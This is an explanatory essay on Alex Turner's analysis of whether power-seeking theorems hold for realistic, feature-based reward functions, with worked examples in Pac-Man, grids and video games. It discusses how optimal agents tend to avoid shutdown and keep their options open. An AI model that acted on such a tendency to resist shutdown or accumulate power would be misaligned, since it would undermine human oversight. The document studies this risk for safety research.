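# Alex Turner's "Instrumental Convergence For Realistic Agent Objectives"

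## The earlier theorem and its assumption about goals

*Instrumental Convergence For Realistic Agent Objectives* is a post by Alex Turner, then an AI alignment researcher at Oregon State University. It was published on January 22, 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Turner and several co-authors had already proved that, for most of the goals one could give an ideal agent, the agent does best by staying alive and keeping its options open. Those proofs counted every conceivable goal. In the post, Turner examines whether the result still holds when only goals that someone might plausibly write down are counted. He finds that it sometimes does, depending on which goals are plausible.

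Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with many different final goals tend to favour the same intermediate steps. For example, a machine built to cure a disease and a machine built to win at chess both do worse if someone switches them off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the case in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it as a thesis in 2012. Sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that the worry projects human drives onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried to take psychology out of the dispute by proving that, in certain environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available, whatever the agent is like.

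### Optimal agents and power

The earlier theorem is about Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards. A Markov decision process has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the chance of each next state based only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent sees the whole state. In Pac-Man, a state is roughly one screen of the game. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a policy assigns an action to each state. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy does better under that function.

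Whether one option beats another depends on how the agent weighs the future. Usually each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. The simplest results concern the limit as γ approaches 1, where the agent maximises its average reward per step. Temporary rewards don't affect this average. For example, an agent that collects 100 points on each of its first ten steps and then stays forever in a state worth 1 has an average reward of 1. A terminal state is one the agent can never leave, such as death or shutdown. If an average-reward agent can only choose between terminal states in the long run, only the reward of the one it ends up in matters.

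Power, for Turner and colleagues, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by asking how well an agent could do from a given state, on average, across many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from state s under reward function R, and E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't affect. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

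Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A terminal state then has power 1/2, the expected value of the only reward the agent can get there. A state from which the agent can step to either of two terminal states has power 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. With three terminal states to choose from, the power is 3/4. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power.

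The measure of power depends on the distribution of reward functions, so a perverse distribution gives misleading results. For example, if all the probability is on a reward function that gives reward only in the "dead" state, that state has as much power as any other in the environment. Turner's first results avoided this by assuming that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, which isn't true of realistic tasks. The 2021 theorem drops that assumption and instead compares each reward function with reshuffled versions of itself.

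### Counting in Pac-Man

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give the argument in miniature. Pac-Man stands at a fork. If he goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he lives and can finish at an apple or at a cherry. Those are the only three terminal states. Let the reward function give 10 to the ghost, 5 to the apple and 0 to the cherry. (The game's own score would never do this, but the theorem holds the maze fixed and lets the rewards vary.) An optimal Pac-Man with these rewards walks into the ghost. There are six ways to hand out the same three numbers:

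| Version | Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry |

Four of the six reward functions in the table favour survival. A permutation reshuffles which outcome gets which number. A reward function's orbit is the set of all versions that permutations can produce from it, so the table shows one complete orbit.

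The split comes from having two fruits and one ghost, and doesn't depend on the numbers 10, 5 and 0. Swapping ghost and apple turns the set {ghost} into {apple}, and swapping ghost and cherry turns it into {cherry}. In the theory's terms, {apple, cherry} contains two copies of {ghost}. A larger set contains a copy of a smaller one if some self-inverse permutation, such as a swap, maps the smaller set onto part of the larger. To count several copies, each permutation must also leave the other copies in place. That holds here, since swapping ghost and apple leaves cherry in place, and swapping ghost and cherry leaves apple in place.

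If the ghost is strictly best under a reward function, swapping the rewards of the ghost and the apple makes the apple strictly best, and swapping those of the ghost and the cherry makes the cherry strictly best. Every ghost-favouring member of an orbit therefore yields two survival-favouring members. None of these is counted twice, because repeating a swap restores the original, so the same swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, and the two swaps give the highest reward to different fruits. Each orbit therefore has at least twice as many survival-favouring members as ghost-favouring ones.

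The same method does not work in reverse. Swapping ghost and apple turns version 2 into a ghost-favouring reward function, but it turns version 3 into version 6, where the cherry still has the highest reward. No single permutation turns all the survival-favouring versions into ghost-favouring ones, because a permutation cannot map both the apple and the cherry to the ghost.

With n copies instead of two, the same argument gives a ratio of at least n to 1. Let a be the number of orbit members that favour the smaller set and b the number that favour the larger. Each of the n permutations maps each of the a members to a different member that favours the larger set, so b ≥ na. Among the members that favour one set over the other, the larger set's share is therefore b/(a + b) ≥ n/(n + 1). A guarantee of this form that holds for every orbit is called an orbit-level tendency.

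The 2021 paper covered only the case n = 1, which guarantees at least half. Turner stated the general ratio soon afterwards in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* (2021). If staying alive opens up a thousand times as many end states as dying, at least 1,000 of every 1,001 versions make survival optimal. The ratio counts only whole copies of the smaller set, however. If dying leads to two possible end states and living leads to 51, the larger set holds 25 separate copies of the smaller one with one state left over, so the guarantee is 25/26. Turner conjectured that the leftover state should also count, which would give 51/53.

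Real environments have more structure than a fork with three exits, and Turner and colleagues handle it in two ways. One set of results holds at every discount rate, but only if everything that can happen after one action includes a copy of everything that can happen after the other, which is a demanding condition. The results for average reward depend only on where the agent ends up, either in a terminal state or in a loop it can repeat forever, so the required matches are much easier to find. Since a terminal state cuts the agent off from every other ending, they conclude that average-reward agents would tend to avoid shutdown when they can. They only conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources.

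Optimal policies can tend towards larger sets of endings without tending to seek power at every step. On a one-way street with five parking spaces, for example, waiting at the first space keeps all five within reach, so it is the power-seeking action. But if the five spaces have different rewards, driving on is optimal for four-fifths of the ways to assign those rewards to the spaces. Turner and colleagues make the same distinction and describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. The two tendencies coincide at a fork like Pac-Man's, where each choice rules out the other's endings.

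### What "most" means

Ties weaken the guarantee. Take a reward function that gives 10 to the ghost, 10 to the apple and 0 to the cherry. Its orbit has only three members. In two of them the ghost ties with a fruit, and in the third both fruits beat the ghost. Survival is therefore strictly better in only one case out of three, not two. The theorem still holds, because survival is at least as good as death in all three. If a reward function gives every outcome the same number, its orbit has one member, and survival and death are equally good under it. So in general the theorem guarantees that the larger set is *at least as good* for n/(n + 1) of the versions, and guarantees that it is *better* for that share only when nothing in the orbit ties. Ties would be extremely rare if every reward were an arbitrary real number, but they are very common when a rule pays for a few things and gives zero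 to everything else.

The more important qualification is that "most" refers to a count within each orbit, where every version counts equally, and not to the probability that a real designer's objective leads to power-seeking. If a designer is 99 percent likely to write down version 1 of the Pac-Man rewards, that designer's Pac-Man will almost certainly walk into the ghost, and the theorem will still be true. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. They also point out that designers try to specify good reward functions, but respond that the harmless members of an orbit may be hard to specify. That response is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

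Because the count covers every orbit, death-favouring reward functions are never the majority in a family that contains all the reshuffled versions of its members.

In *Environmental Structure Can Cause Instrumental Convergence* (2021), a companion post to the theorem, Turner considered whether simple goals might still be safe. Suppose a short program computes a reward function that favours death. Adding a few lines that swap the right states before looking up the reward produces a survival-favouring reward function that is barely longer. Simplicity alone therefore can't rule out power-seeking. However, the argument gives only a weak bound on probability. If each extra bit of program length halves an objective's probability, and the swap adds 15 bits, the argument guarantees the survival-favouring objectives only about 1/33,000 of the probability of the death-favouring ones. The number of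 bits the swap adds can also grow with the complexity of the environment. Turner thought the true figure was far higher than this bound, but did not prove it.

### Must every reshuffled goal be a possible goal?

This counting assumes that someone might specify any of the six versions in the table. If designers could specify only versions 1 and 4, every available objective would send Pac-Man into the ghost, and they couldn't use the four-to-two split in the full orbit to predict what their own agent would do. The original argument rules this out by assuming closure: if someone might specify an objective, someone might also specify any permutation of it.

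Turner attacks this assumption in the January 2022 post. He objects that people reward agents for things they can observe, using simple rules. Pac-Man gains points for eating dots, a football-playing AI for scoring a touchdown, and a robot hand for solving a Rubik's cube. Shuffling the rewards in any of these examples across all the states of the environment usually destroys the rule. One screen of Pac-Man might then earn a large reward and a nearly identical screen none, for no reason anyone could state. To specify such an objective, a designer would more or less have to list the states one at a time.

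A hundred different rewards can be assigned to a hundred outcomes in about 10^158 ways. There are fewer than 10^31 descriptions of 100 bits or less, so almost none of those assignments has a description that short. A hundred outcomes is also very few, and Turner remarks that in an environment with a trillion states, choosing a separate number for each is practically impossible.

Turner had already listed this problem as a limitation in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. He wrote that real reward functions often depend only on certain features of a state. Most permutations of such a reward function would still favour power-seeking in the situations the theorem covers, but they need not depend only on those features, so it may be impossible to express them in practice.

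## Rewards that depend only on features

A designer who rewards an agent by a rule usually picks a few things to measure and decides how much each is worth. In the January 2022 post, Turner models this with a featurization, which describes each state by a short list of numbers, its features. The reward depends on the state only through that list. In the simplest case the dependence is linear:

R(s) = feat(s) · α

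Here feat(s) is the list of features of state s, and α lists a weight for each feature. The reward is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. If keys have a weight of 5 and swords a weight of 2, a screen that shows two keys and one sword earns a reward of 12. Two states with the same features earn the same reward, however much they differ in other ways.

Permutations can now act on the weights instead of the states. The orbit of a list of weights contains every way of assigning those weights to the features, and each assignment gives a rule as simple as the original. But there are usually far fewer features than states, so there are far fewer permutations, and there may be too few for the counting argument to work. Turner applies the argument to three small grids and gets a different result for each.

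### A grid with three shapes

The agent starts on a square and can go left or right. Left takes it to a blank square, from which it can move on to a triangle. Right takes it to another blank square, from which it can move on to a circle or a star. The agent can stay on any square and maximises its average reward per step, so only the square where it finally settles matters.

The features record which shape the agent is standing on, in the order triangle, circle, star. Going left makes two feature vectors available, (1,0,0) for the triangle and (0,0,0) for the blank square. Going right makes three available: (0,1,0), (0,0,1) and (0,0,0). With weights (3,2,1), the triangle pays 3, the circle 2, the star 1 and a blank square nothing. The full orbit of those weights looks like this:

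| Triangle | Circle | Star | Best on the left | Best on the right | Better side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Right |

Right wins in four of the six cases because, as in Pac-Man, the right side contains two copies of the left. Swapping the triangle and circle entries turns the left-hand vectors into (0,1,0) and (0,0,0), and swapping triangle and star turns them into (0,0,1) and (0,0,0). All of these vectors are available on the right. Both copies include the zero vector, since no permutation can change it. Turner and Tadepalli's definition of a copy allows this overlap, and they note in a footnote that a stricter definition would exclude cases where copies share such a vector.

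If a designer could instead give each square its own arbitrary reward, the theorem would guarantee less. The agent can settle on two squares to the left and three to the right. The three on the right contain only one whole copy of the two on the left, so the guarantee is 1/2. Turner's conjecture about leftover states would raise it to 3/5. Turner and Tadepalli still list that rule as a conjecture, with two outcomes against three as their example. The 3/5 figure is easy to check by hand on this grid. If the five squares all have different rewards, the highest reward falls on each square equally often across the orbit, so it falls on the right 3/5 of the time. The general rule is still unproved, and it also has to cover probability distributions over reward functions.

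Even 3/5 is less than 2/3, so this featurization strengthens the tendency. Under arbitrary rewards, either blank square might be the best place on the grid. When the reward depends only on shape, both blank squares have reward 0 and drop out of the comparison, which is then between one shape and two instead of between two squares and three.

The blank squares matter again when all the weights are negative. With weights (−1,−2,−3), every shape has negative reward, so the best an agent can do on either side is to settle on the blank square and collect 0. Left and right tie for all six permutations of the weights, so the theorem still holds, but only in its weak sense.

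How much this matters depends on how often all three weights are negative. If the weights are independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero, this happens one time in eight. Overall, right is strictly better with probability 7/12, left is strictly better with probability 7/24, and the two tie the rest of the time. Right is still better twice as often as left, but because of the ties it is better about 58 percent of the time rather than 67.

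### When shuffling states also shuffles features

On a grid this small, one can see the copies directly in the lists of feature vectors. In a larger environment, it may be easier to find a symmetry among the states. But Turner had noted in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* that the shuffled rewards may no longer depend only on the features. According to the post, this doesn't happen if shuffling the states and then reading off the features gives the same result as reading off the features and then shuffling those.

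The shapes grid meets the condition for the following permutation of states, written φ. It swaps the triangle square with the circle square and the left blank square with the right one, and it leaves the star and the starting square alone. Now start from the triangle square and do the two operations in each order:

1. Apply φ, which gives the circle square. Its features are (0,1,0).
2. Read the features of the triangle square, which are (1,0,0). Then swap the triangle and circle entries, which gives (0,1,0).

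The results agree. For the left blank square, φ gives the right blank square, with features (0,0,0). Reading the features first also gives (0,0,0), and swapping two zeros changes nothing. The circle and the right blank square work the same way in reverse. The star and the starting square stay where they are, and the swap doesn't affect their features. So for every state on the grid,

feat(φ(s)) = P feat(s)

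where P is the operation that swaps the triangle and circle entries of a list. Mathematicians say that two such operations commute.

It follows that a shuffle of the states' rewards amounts to a shuffle of the weights. Give the agent the weights Pα, with the triangle and circle weights swapped, and work out the reward at φ(s):

feat(φ(s)) · Pα = P feat(s) · Pα = feat(s) · α

The last step holds because swapping the same two entries in both lists only changes the order of the sum. The state φ(s) therefore earns the same reward under the new weights as s did under the old ones. The argument depends on the fact that if the original reward can be written as weights on the features, so can the shuffled one.

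A different permutation of the same grid shows how this can fail. It swaps the triangle with the circle as before, but swaps the left blank square with the star. This still makes a valid copy of the states, because it sends the two squares on the left to two squares on the right. Applied to the rewards from weights (3,2,1), however, it gives the left blank square the star's reward of 1 and leaves the right blank square with a reward of 0. Both squares have the features (0,0,0), so a designer who rewards only shapes can't produce these rewards with any choice of weights.

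Turner presents the condition as sufficient, not necessary. He also suspected that it is relevant to which features a good model of the world should use, though he wasn't yet sure how.

### Coordinates

If the features are the agent's coordinates, the reward is α₁x + α₂y. On the first grid that uses these features, the agent starts at (0,0). If it goes up, it can only end at (0,1), but if it goes right, it can end at (1,0). With weights (−1,1), the reward is 1 at (0,1) and −1 at (1,0), so up is better. With weights (1,−1), the two rewards are swapped, so right is better.

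The same swap works for any weights. If going up is strictly better, then α₂ is larger than any reward available on the right, including the α₁ at (1,0). After the swap, going up earns only α₁, while going right can earn at least α₂, and any further squares on the right only add options. The swap therefore pairs each list of weights that favours up with one that favours right, so right is at least as good for at least half of every orbit.

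The theorem gives no guarantee in either direction for the other coordinate grid, even though the grid is symmetrical about the start. Going left takes the agent to (−1,0), from which it can continue to (−1,−1). Going right takes it to (1,0), from which it can continue to (1,1). Two features allow only one swap, which turns the left-hand vectors into (0,−1) and (−1,−1). Neither is available on the right, and swapping the features of the right-hand vectors doesn't produce the left-hand ones either.

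In some orbits, every member favours the same side, so a cleverer proof wouldn't help. With weights (−1,−1), the agent can earn 2 by going left to (−1,−1), but at best −1 by going right. Swapping equal weights changes nothing, so this orbit has only one member, which favours left. The orbit of (1,1) also has only one member, which favours right. Orbits with unequal weights can also be one-sided, since (−1,−2) and (−2,−1) both favour left.

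A short calculation covers every case. The best reward on the left is −α₁ + max(0, −α₂), since the agent takes the extra step down only if that pays. The best on the right is α₁ + max(0, α₂). The difference between them simplifies to

best right − best left = 2α₁ + α₂

Right is better when this is positive, and left is better when it is negative. An orbit has one member that strictly favours right and another that strictly favours left only if the weights have opposite signs and each is less than twice the size of the other. Otherwise, at least one side has no member of the orbit that strictly favours it.

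The visible symmetry on this grid is a sign reversal. Changing (x,y) to (−x,−y) maps the squares on the left exactly onto those on the right, and changing the sign of both weights turns a preference for one side into an equal preference for the other. If every list of weights is as likely as its negative, left and right are therefore the better choice equally often. However, a sign reversal isn't a permutation, and this argument requires negative weights to be as plausible as positive ones. A designer who uses only positive weights will get an agent that goes right every time. In the opposite case, Turner describes an agent that can be made to "hate everything" and seeks negative feature values or, if it can't get those, a vector of zeros.

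This result depends partly on the choice of features. The same squares could be described by four features, the distances east, west, north and south of the start. A permutation that swaps east with west and north with south then turns the left-hand options into the right-hand ones and vice versa, which guarantees each side at least half of every orbit in the weak sense. However, the four features also allow a wider range of rewards, because a designer could reward distance east and distance west at the same time, whereas with plain coordinates rewarding one means penalising the other.

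### A description that hides the options

On the shapes grid the features strengthened the tendency. Turner notes in a footnote that features can also weaken it. The example has two features, one equal to 1 if the agent is dead and the other equal to 1 if it is alive. Suppose that for every ending in which the agent is dead there are a thousand in which it is alive. If each ending can have its own reward, the reward functions that favour survival outnumber those that favour death by perhaps 1,000 to 1. Under the two features, all the surviving endings have the same vector, (0,1), and all the dead ones have (1,0). Weights of 2 for dead and 1 for alive favour death, and the swapped weights favour survival. The orbit contains only these two weightings, so the ratio falls to 1 to 1.

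*The More Power At Stake* points out that the guarantee stays the same if a finer description splits the endings on both sides by the same factor, since one ending against n gives the same ratio as two against 2n. A reader replied that a description may give one side more detail, which would make that side count for more, and Turner agreed. The alive/dead features are an extreme case of this unevenness, because they merge a thousand endings on one side and none on the other. So a ratio like 1,000 to 1 depends on both the environment and how finely the rewards can distinguish the endings on each side.

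The 1 to 1 ratio is still only a count within an orbit. In practice, hardly any designer working with these two features would put the larger weight on "dead".

### Leaving the first room in Montezuma's Revenge

In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The first room contains a key, and all the other items are deeper in the temple. They ask whether an agent will tend to leave the first room.

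Turner considers an agent whose reward depends only on the screen it sees at the end of a long run. If any screen can have any reward, the tendency to leave is very strong, because leaving opens up more rooms, scores and combinations of items, and so far more screens. He then makes the reward depend only on four features, the number of each kind of item in the player's inventory on the final screen. The designer now chooses four numbers instead of one for every possible screen.

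A player who stays in the first room can finish with one key or with nothing, so the available vectors are (1,0,0,0) and (0,0,0,0). A player who leaves can finish with just a sword, just a torch, just an amulet, or nothing. Swapping the key with each of the other three items gives three copies of the first-room set, so the ratio is at least 3 to 1 in favour of leaving. This is much lower than the ratio for arbitrary rewards, but it applies to rewards that a person might actually write.

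The ratio is a lower bound, and for many weights the tendency is stronger. A player who explores a few more rooms can finish with both a key and a sword. If both have positive weights, that beats a key alone, so if all four weights are positive, leaving is better under every permutation of them. Staying can be better only if the sword's weight is zero or negative, as with a weight of 1 for keys and −1 for everything else. That orbit has four members, and in three of them the one item with positive weight lies outside the first room.

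The proof treats the empty-handed ending separately. The idealised player is equally likely to pick any of the final screens with the highest reward. When finishing with nothing is best, those are all the screens that show an empty inventory, and Turner and Tadepalli argue that the vast majority of them require leaving the room. On the shapes grid, all-negative weights produced a tie between left and right. Here they make the player likely to leave, but only because it breaks ties at random and so many of the tied screens are outside the room.

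The proposition covers all lists of four weights, positive or negative, but the last line of its proof names only positive ones. The argument as written needs some such restriction. When every weight is negative, one step uses a share, which can't exceed 1, as an upper bound on a sum that can be nearly 2. The gap looks easy to repair. If at least one weight is positive, finishing with nothing is never best, and the three swaps suffice. If all the weights are negative, finishing with nothing is always best, and the random choice among empty-handed screens favours leaving for every permutation.

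All-zero weights cause more trouble for a learning algorithm than for an idealised player. The algorithm gets no signal from the reward and, as Turner and Tadepalli note, tends to produce an agent that stays in the first room. Permuting four zeros gives four zeros, so no permutation of the weights would make the agent leave. Turner and Tadepalli exclude this case when they turn to trained agents.

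## Which objectives are plausible

Linear features are one way of limiting what a designer can write down. The January 2022 post also gives a condition that covers any such limit. Let D be the plausible set, meaning the objectives that designers might actually specify. Let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger set that contains n copies of A, and let φ₁, …, φₙ be the permutations that turn A into those copies. Write f(A | u) for the probability that the agent ends up in A when its objective is u. Turner's condition is then:

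if u is in D and f(A | u) > f(B | u), then φᵢ·u is also in D, for every i from 1 to n.

The counting argument works inside D if, for every objective favouring A that someone might plausibly write, someone might also plausibly write each of the n permuted versions that favour B. In every orbit, the plausible objectives that favour B then outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1.

This is weaker than the closure the 2021 theorem assumed, because it concerns only the objectives that favour A and only n permutations of each. An objective that favours B can be in D even if none of its permuted versions are.

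### Three outcomes again

Pac-Man's fork is small enough to test the condition by hand. The rewards are listed in the order ghost, apple, cherry. A contains only the ghost, B contains the two fruits, and the permutations are the two swaps from before.

| Plausible set | Favour the ghost | Favour survival | Does the condition hold for both swaps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10,5,0) and (10,0,5) | 2 | 0 | No |
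| The same two and (5,10,0) | 2 | 1 | No |
| (10,5,0), (5,10,0) and (0,5,10) | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| All six versions | 2 | 4 | Yes |

Adding (5,10,0) to the two ghost-favouring versions supplies one of the permuted versions the condition requires, but (0,5,10), (0,10,5) and (5,0,10) are still missing. The set with one ghost-favouring objective and its two swapped versions has the full ratio of 2 to 1, although it contains only half the orbit.

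The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the plausible set is (10,5,0), (10,0,5), (5,10,0) and (5,0,10). Two objectives favour the ghost and two favour survival, so at least as many favour survival as death. But swapping the ghost with the apple takes (10,0,5) outside the set, and swapping the ghost with the cherry takes (10,5,0) outside it, so neither swap alone can prove the tie.

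Therefore, only objectives that favour A make closure harder, because each requires n others to be plausible too. Adding an objective that favours B never breaks the condition and may supply a missing version. Turner explains this correctly at first, but then writes that adding "A-dispreferring" objectives makes the condition harder to satisfy, which appears to be a slip for "A-preferring".

### What else the proof needs

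Closure of the plausible set doesn't produce a tendency by itself, because the agent must also respond to the permutations in the right way. The post refers to lemma B.7 in Turner and Tadepalli's paper. The lemma uses self-inverse permutations and has four conditions. B₁, …, Bₙ denote parts of B, which in the simplest case are the copies of A.

1. If u favours A, then the agent is at least as likely to end up in Bᵢ under φᵢ·u as it was to end up in A under u.
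2. If u favours A, then every φᵢ·u is in the plausible set.
3. The agent is never more likely to end up in Bᵢ than in B as a whole.
4. If u favours B, then applying φᵢ doesn't make the agent less likely to end up in any of the other parts Bⱼ.

Condition 2 is closure. An optimal Pac-Man meets the other three conditions. Condition 1 holds because the swaps send him from the ghost to the apple or the cherry. Condition 3 holds because both of these are fruits. Condition 4 holds because if the cherry has the highest reward, it still does after the ghost and the apple are swapped.

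Condition 4 prevents double counting. Turner and Tadepalli show why the lemma needs it with an unusual decision rule whose parameters are the six orderings of the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The agent walks into the ghost under (1,3,2), (2,1,3) and (3,2,1), and survives under the other three. All six orderings are plausible, and both swaps turn every ghost-favouring ordering into a survival-favouring one. But each survival-favouring ordering comes from two different ghost-favouring ones, so the count is three against three rather than the 2 to 1 that the lemma would guarantee without Condition 4.

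Condition 1 also needs a small correction. As stated, it covers only objectives that favour A, but the proof also applies it to their permuted versions. If it doesn't hold for those, ties can make the lemma fail. Suppose a single permutation swaps two objectives. Under the first, the agent ends up in A half the time and in B a fifth of the time. Under the second, it ends up in A half the time and in B half the time. All four conditions hold with n = 1, yet the first objective strictly favours A and neither strictly favours B. Requiring condition 1 for every plausible objective rules this case out. Agents whose choices depend only on the expected utility of their options meet this stronger requirement, provided B contains the copies and the permutations leave the full set of options unchanged. For such agents, closure is the only condition that depends on which objectives designers might write.

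### StarCraft II and Minecraft

Turner applies this reasoning to two video games. In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other. He imagines using reinforcement learning to train a neural network to play it. The reward at the end of each game is a weighted sum of the resources the agent holds. Only the weights in this sum vary, while the opponent's policy and the training settings stay fixed. The function f now gives the probability that training produces a network whose games go a certain way.

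Turner divides the possible weights by sign:

- **All zero.** Every game earns the same reward, so training changes nothing, and the randomly initialised network soon loses to any reasonable opponent.
- **All negative.** The network learns to throw its resources away and collect no more. After that, training is indifferent to whether it loses the game.
- **At least one positive.** The network learns to gather as much of that resource as it can, which means staying in the game.

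Reordering a list of weights doesn't change their signs, so no permutation moves a list from one of these groups to another. Permuting all-zero weights, as in Montezuma's Revenge, changes nothing, so closure holds trivially, but condition 1 fails. Condition 1 also fails for negative weights, even if every reordering of them is plausible. If designers might use only weights with a positive entry, Turner expects none of the resulting agents to favour an early defeat. He notes that closure then doesn't require checking whether the permuted versions are plausible. The result in this game therefore depends on which orbits are in the plausible set, and hardly at all on whether each orbit is complete.

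In the Minecraft example, the agent's reward after two in-game days is α₁ times the amount of iron ore in chests within 100 blocks of its starting point, plus α₂ times the amount of coal. If both weights are zero, training doesn't steer the agent towards the few sequences of actions that would gain it power. If both are negative, the agent learns little beyond not hoarding ore or coal in chests, because an untrained agent is unlikely to do that anyway and so probably already has the best possible score of zero. Turner expects the agent to stay alive if a weight is positive and the learning process is good enough.

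These are arguments about what training would do, and Turner trained no agent in either game. He concedes that the analysis reaches no conclusion one "couldn't have figured out pre-theoretically". The theorem adds little here because the important step, that an agent rewarded for iron will try to stay alive, comes from knowing the game.

A commenter on the post questioned the case of negative weights, arguing that in a two-player game, an agent that wants to end with few resources might still do best to defeat its opponent so that the opponent can't interfere. Turner answered that he had assumed a fixed opponent, and that a StarCraft player can get rid of its resources by quickly building units. The commenter accepted this for the standard game but asked about versions in which players start with many more resources. If the reward depends on the resources held at the end, an agent might build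 up its strength, cripple its opponent and then spend everything safely. Even a player alone on the map might construct buildings to spend faster. Turner agreed that such games could reward power-seeking, but said he had meant his remark to apply to the actual game, not to negative weights in general.

The exchange doesn't refute his StarCraft example, but it limits what anyone can infer from it. With negative weights, the best possible ending is an empty stockpile. Whether the agent has a reason to become strong depends on whether strength helps it empty the stockpile, which the sign of the weights doesn't determine. Strength helps if getting rid of resources takes factories or a beaten opponent, but not if a weak player can do it as easily as a strong one.

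### Objectives about histories

The objectives so far have depended on the agent's final state or on features of it. An objective could also depend on the whole course of events. An action-observation history records everything the agent did and saw, while an observation history leaves out the actions. Turner's earlier post, *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments* (2021), found that the tendency differs greatly between these kinds of objective. The 2022 post explains the difference by closure.

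Suppose an agent acts twice and can go left or right each time. If it goes left first, it dies, and its second move has no effect. If it goes right first, it lives, and its second move decides which of two screens it sees. The four possible action-observation histories are left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right, and the agent dies in the first two. A permutation that swaps left-left with right-left, and left-right with right-right, turns every utility function that favours dying into one that favours living, and vice versa. The two kinds are therefore equally numerous, so utility functions over these histories don't tend to favour either living or dying.

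Now suppose the utility function can't depend on actions. The two histories that begin with death look identical, because the agent sees the same death screen in both. That leaves one way to die and two ways to live, so the ratio becomes 2 to 1, as in Pac-Man.

The change removes some objectives from the plausible set. For example, one utility function ignores actions and gives 0 to death, 10 to one living screen and 5 to the other. The earlier permutation turns it into a function that gives 10 to left-left and 5 to left-right. But those two histories contain the same observations, so any utility function over observations must give them the same value, and the permuted function is not in the restricted set. The set is therefore no longer closed under the permutation that balanced death against survival, and a tendency towards survival appears. Removing objectives has strengthened instrumental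 convergence, much as the shape features did on the small grid.

A longer example, in which the agent takes ten more actions after its first move, shows how objectives about states compare. Each action by a living agent determines which of two screens it sees, while a dead agent sees only the death screen.

| The objective can depend on | Histories or endings after death | Histories or endings after survival | Ratio | Turner's ranking |
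|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and observations | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 to 1 | No convergence |
| Observations only | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 to 1 | Strong |
| The last screen only | 1 | 2 | 2 to 1 | Moderate |

The bottom row covers ordinary reward functions over states, under which all that matters is where an average-reward agent settles. The guarantee is much weaker for these functions because the number of possible last observations doesn't grow exponentially with time, as the number of possible observation histories does.

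A commenter was puzzled by the top row and asked whether Turner had changed his mind, and whether adding some observation of actions to a realistic utility function would now solve power-seeking. The commenter also pointed out that many utility functions over action-observation histories ignore the actions and should still show strong convergence. This is right, and it is consistent with the ranking, which concerns most members of a set rather than all of them. In the two-step example, a utility function ignores actions only if it gives left-left and left-right the same number. If each number is drawn at random from 1 to 100, this happens one time in a hundred. In the longer example, all 1,024 death histories would need to match. Such functions barely affect the count over the whole set, though they may include nearly everything a designer would write. Making actions available to the objective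 therefore does not by itself solve power-seeking, because the designer may still ignore them.

A reader of the 2021 theorem had raised a similar point with Turner. The reader imagined taking any environment and adding a device that logs every action but affects nothing else. Each state would then include the log, so states that used to be the same would differ, and a reward function over states could reward any sequence of actions. Instrumental convergence would disappear for most reward functions. The reader thought it made no sense that a passive log could do this.

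Turner accepted the mathematics but not the conclusion. He argued that the original environment's reward functions still exist in the new one, as the functions that ignore the log, and that they favour avoiding shutdown as much as before. He also argued that the log differs from an ordinary recording, because a security camera in the room stops recording meaningful choices once the agent is destroyed, while the imagined device keeps logging a dead agent's actions. The balance in the two-step example depends on the same assumption, since it counts the dead agent's second move. The reader replied that one could imagine the agent shut in a box, where its choices are still detectable but affect nothing outside.

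They also disagreed about whether favouring simple reward functions would restore convergence. The reader argued that it would, because very few of the reward functions that depend on a long log have short descriptions. Turner was unsure, because a function that gives a reward of 1 if the log begins with a given sequence of actions also has a short description. They didn't settle the matter, but on both views the answer depends on which reward functions people are likely to choose.

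### How expressive real objectives are

At the end of the January 2022 post, Turner marks a limitation he had listed earlier as handled, namely that his theorems ignored how people express reward functions in practice. He thinks it is "reasonably clear" how to apply the results to realistic objectives. He also thinks the methods people use to specify objectives are expressive enough for closure to hold in the appropriate situations. He gives no argument for this belief in the post, and he doesn't examine any real specification method to see which objectives it makes plausible.

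The belief is easiest to defend for weighted features. A designer who can give keys a weight of 5 and swords a weight of 2 can just as easily swap the two weights. The theorem applies if the features are also arranged so that permuting their weights changes the agent's choice in the required way.

But D contains the objectives that people might actually specify, and people choose weights for reasons, so being able to type an objective doesn't make it plausible. A designer who wants Pac-Man to reach the ghost could type any of the six versions in the table but would consider only two of them. Enlarging D to include everything the designer can type would make closure easy to establish, but the resulting ratio would be less informative about what the designer will do.

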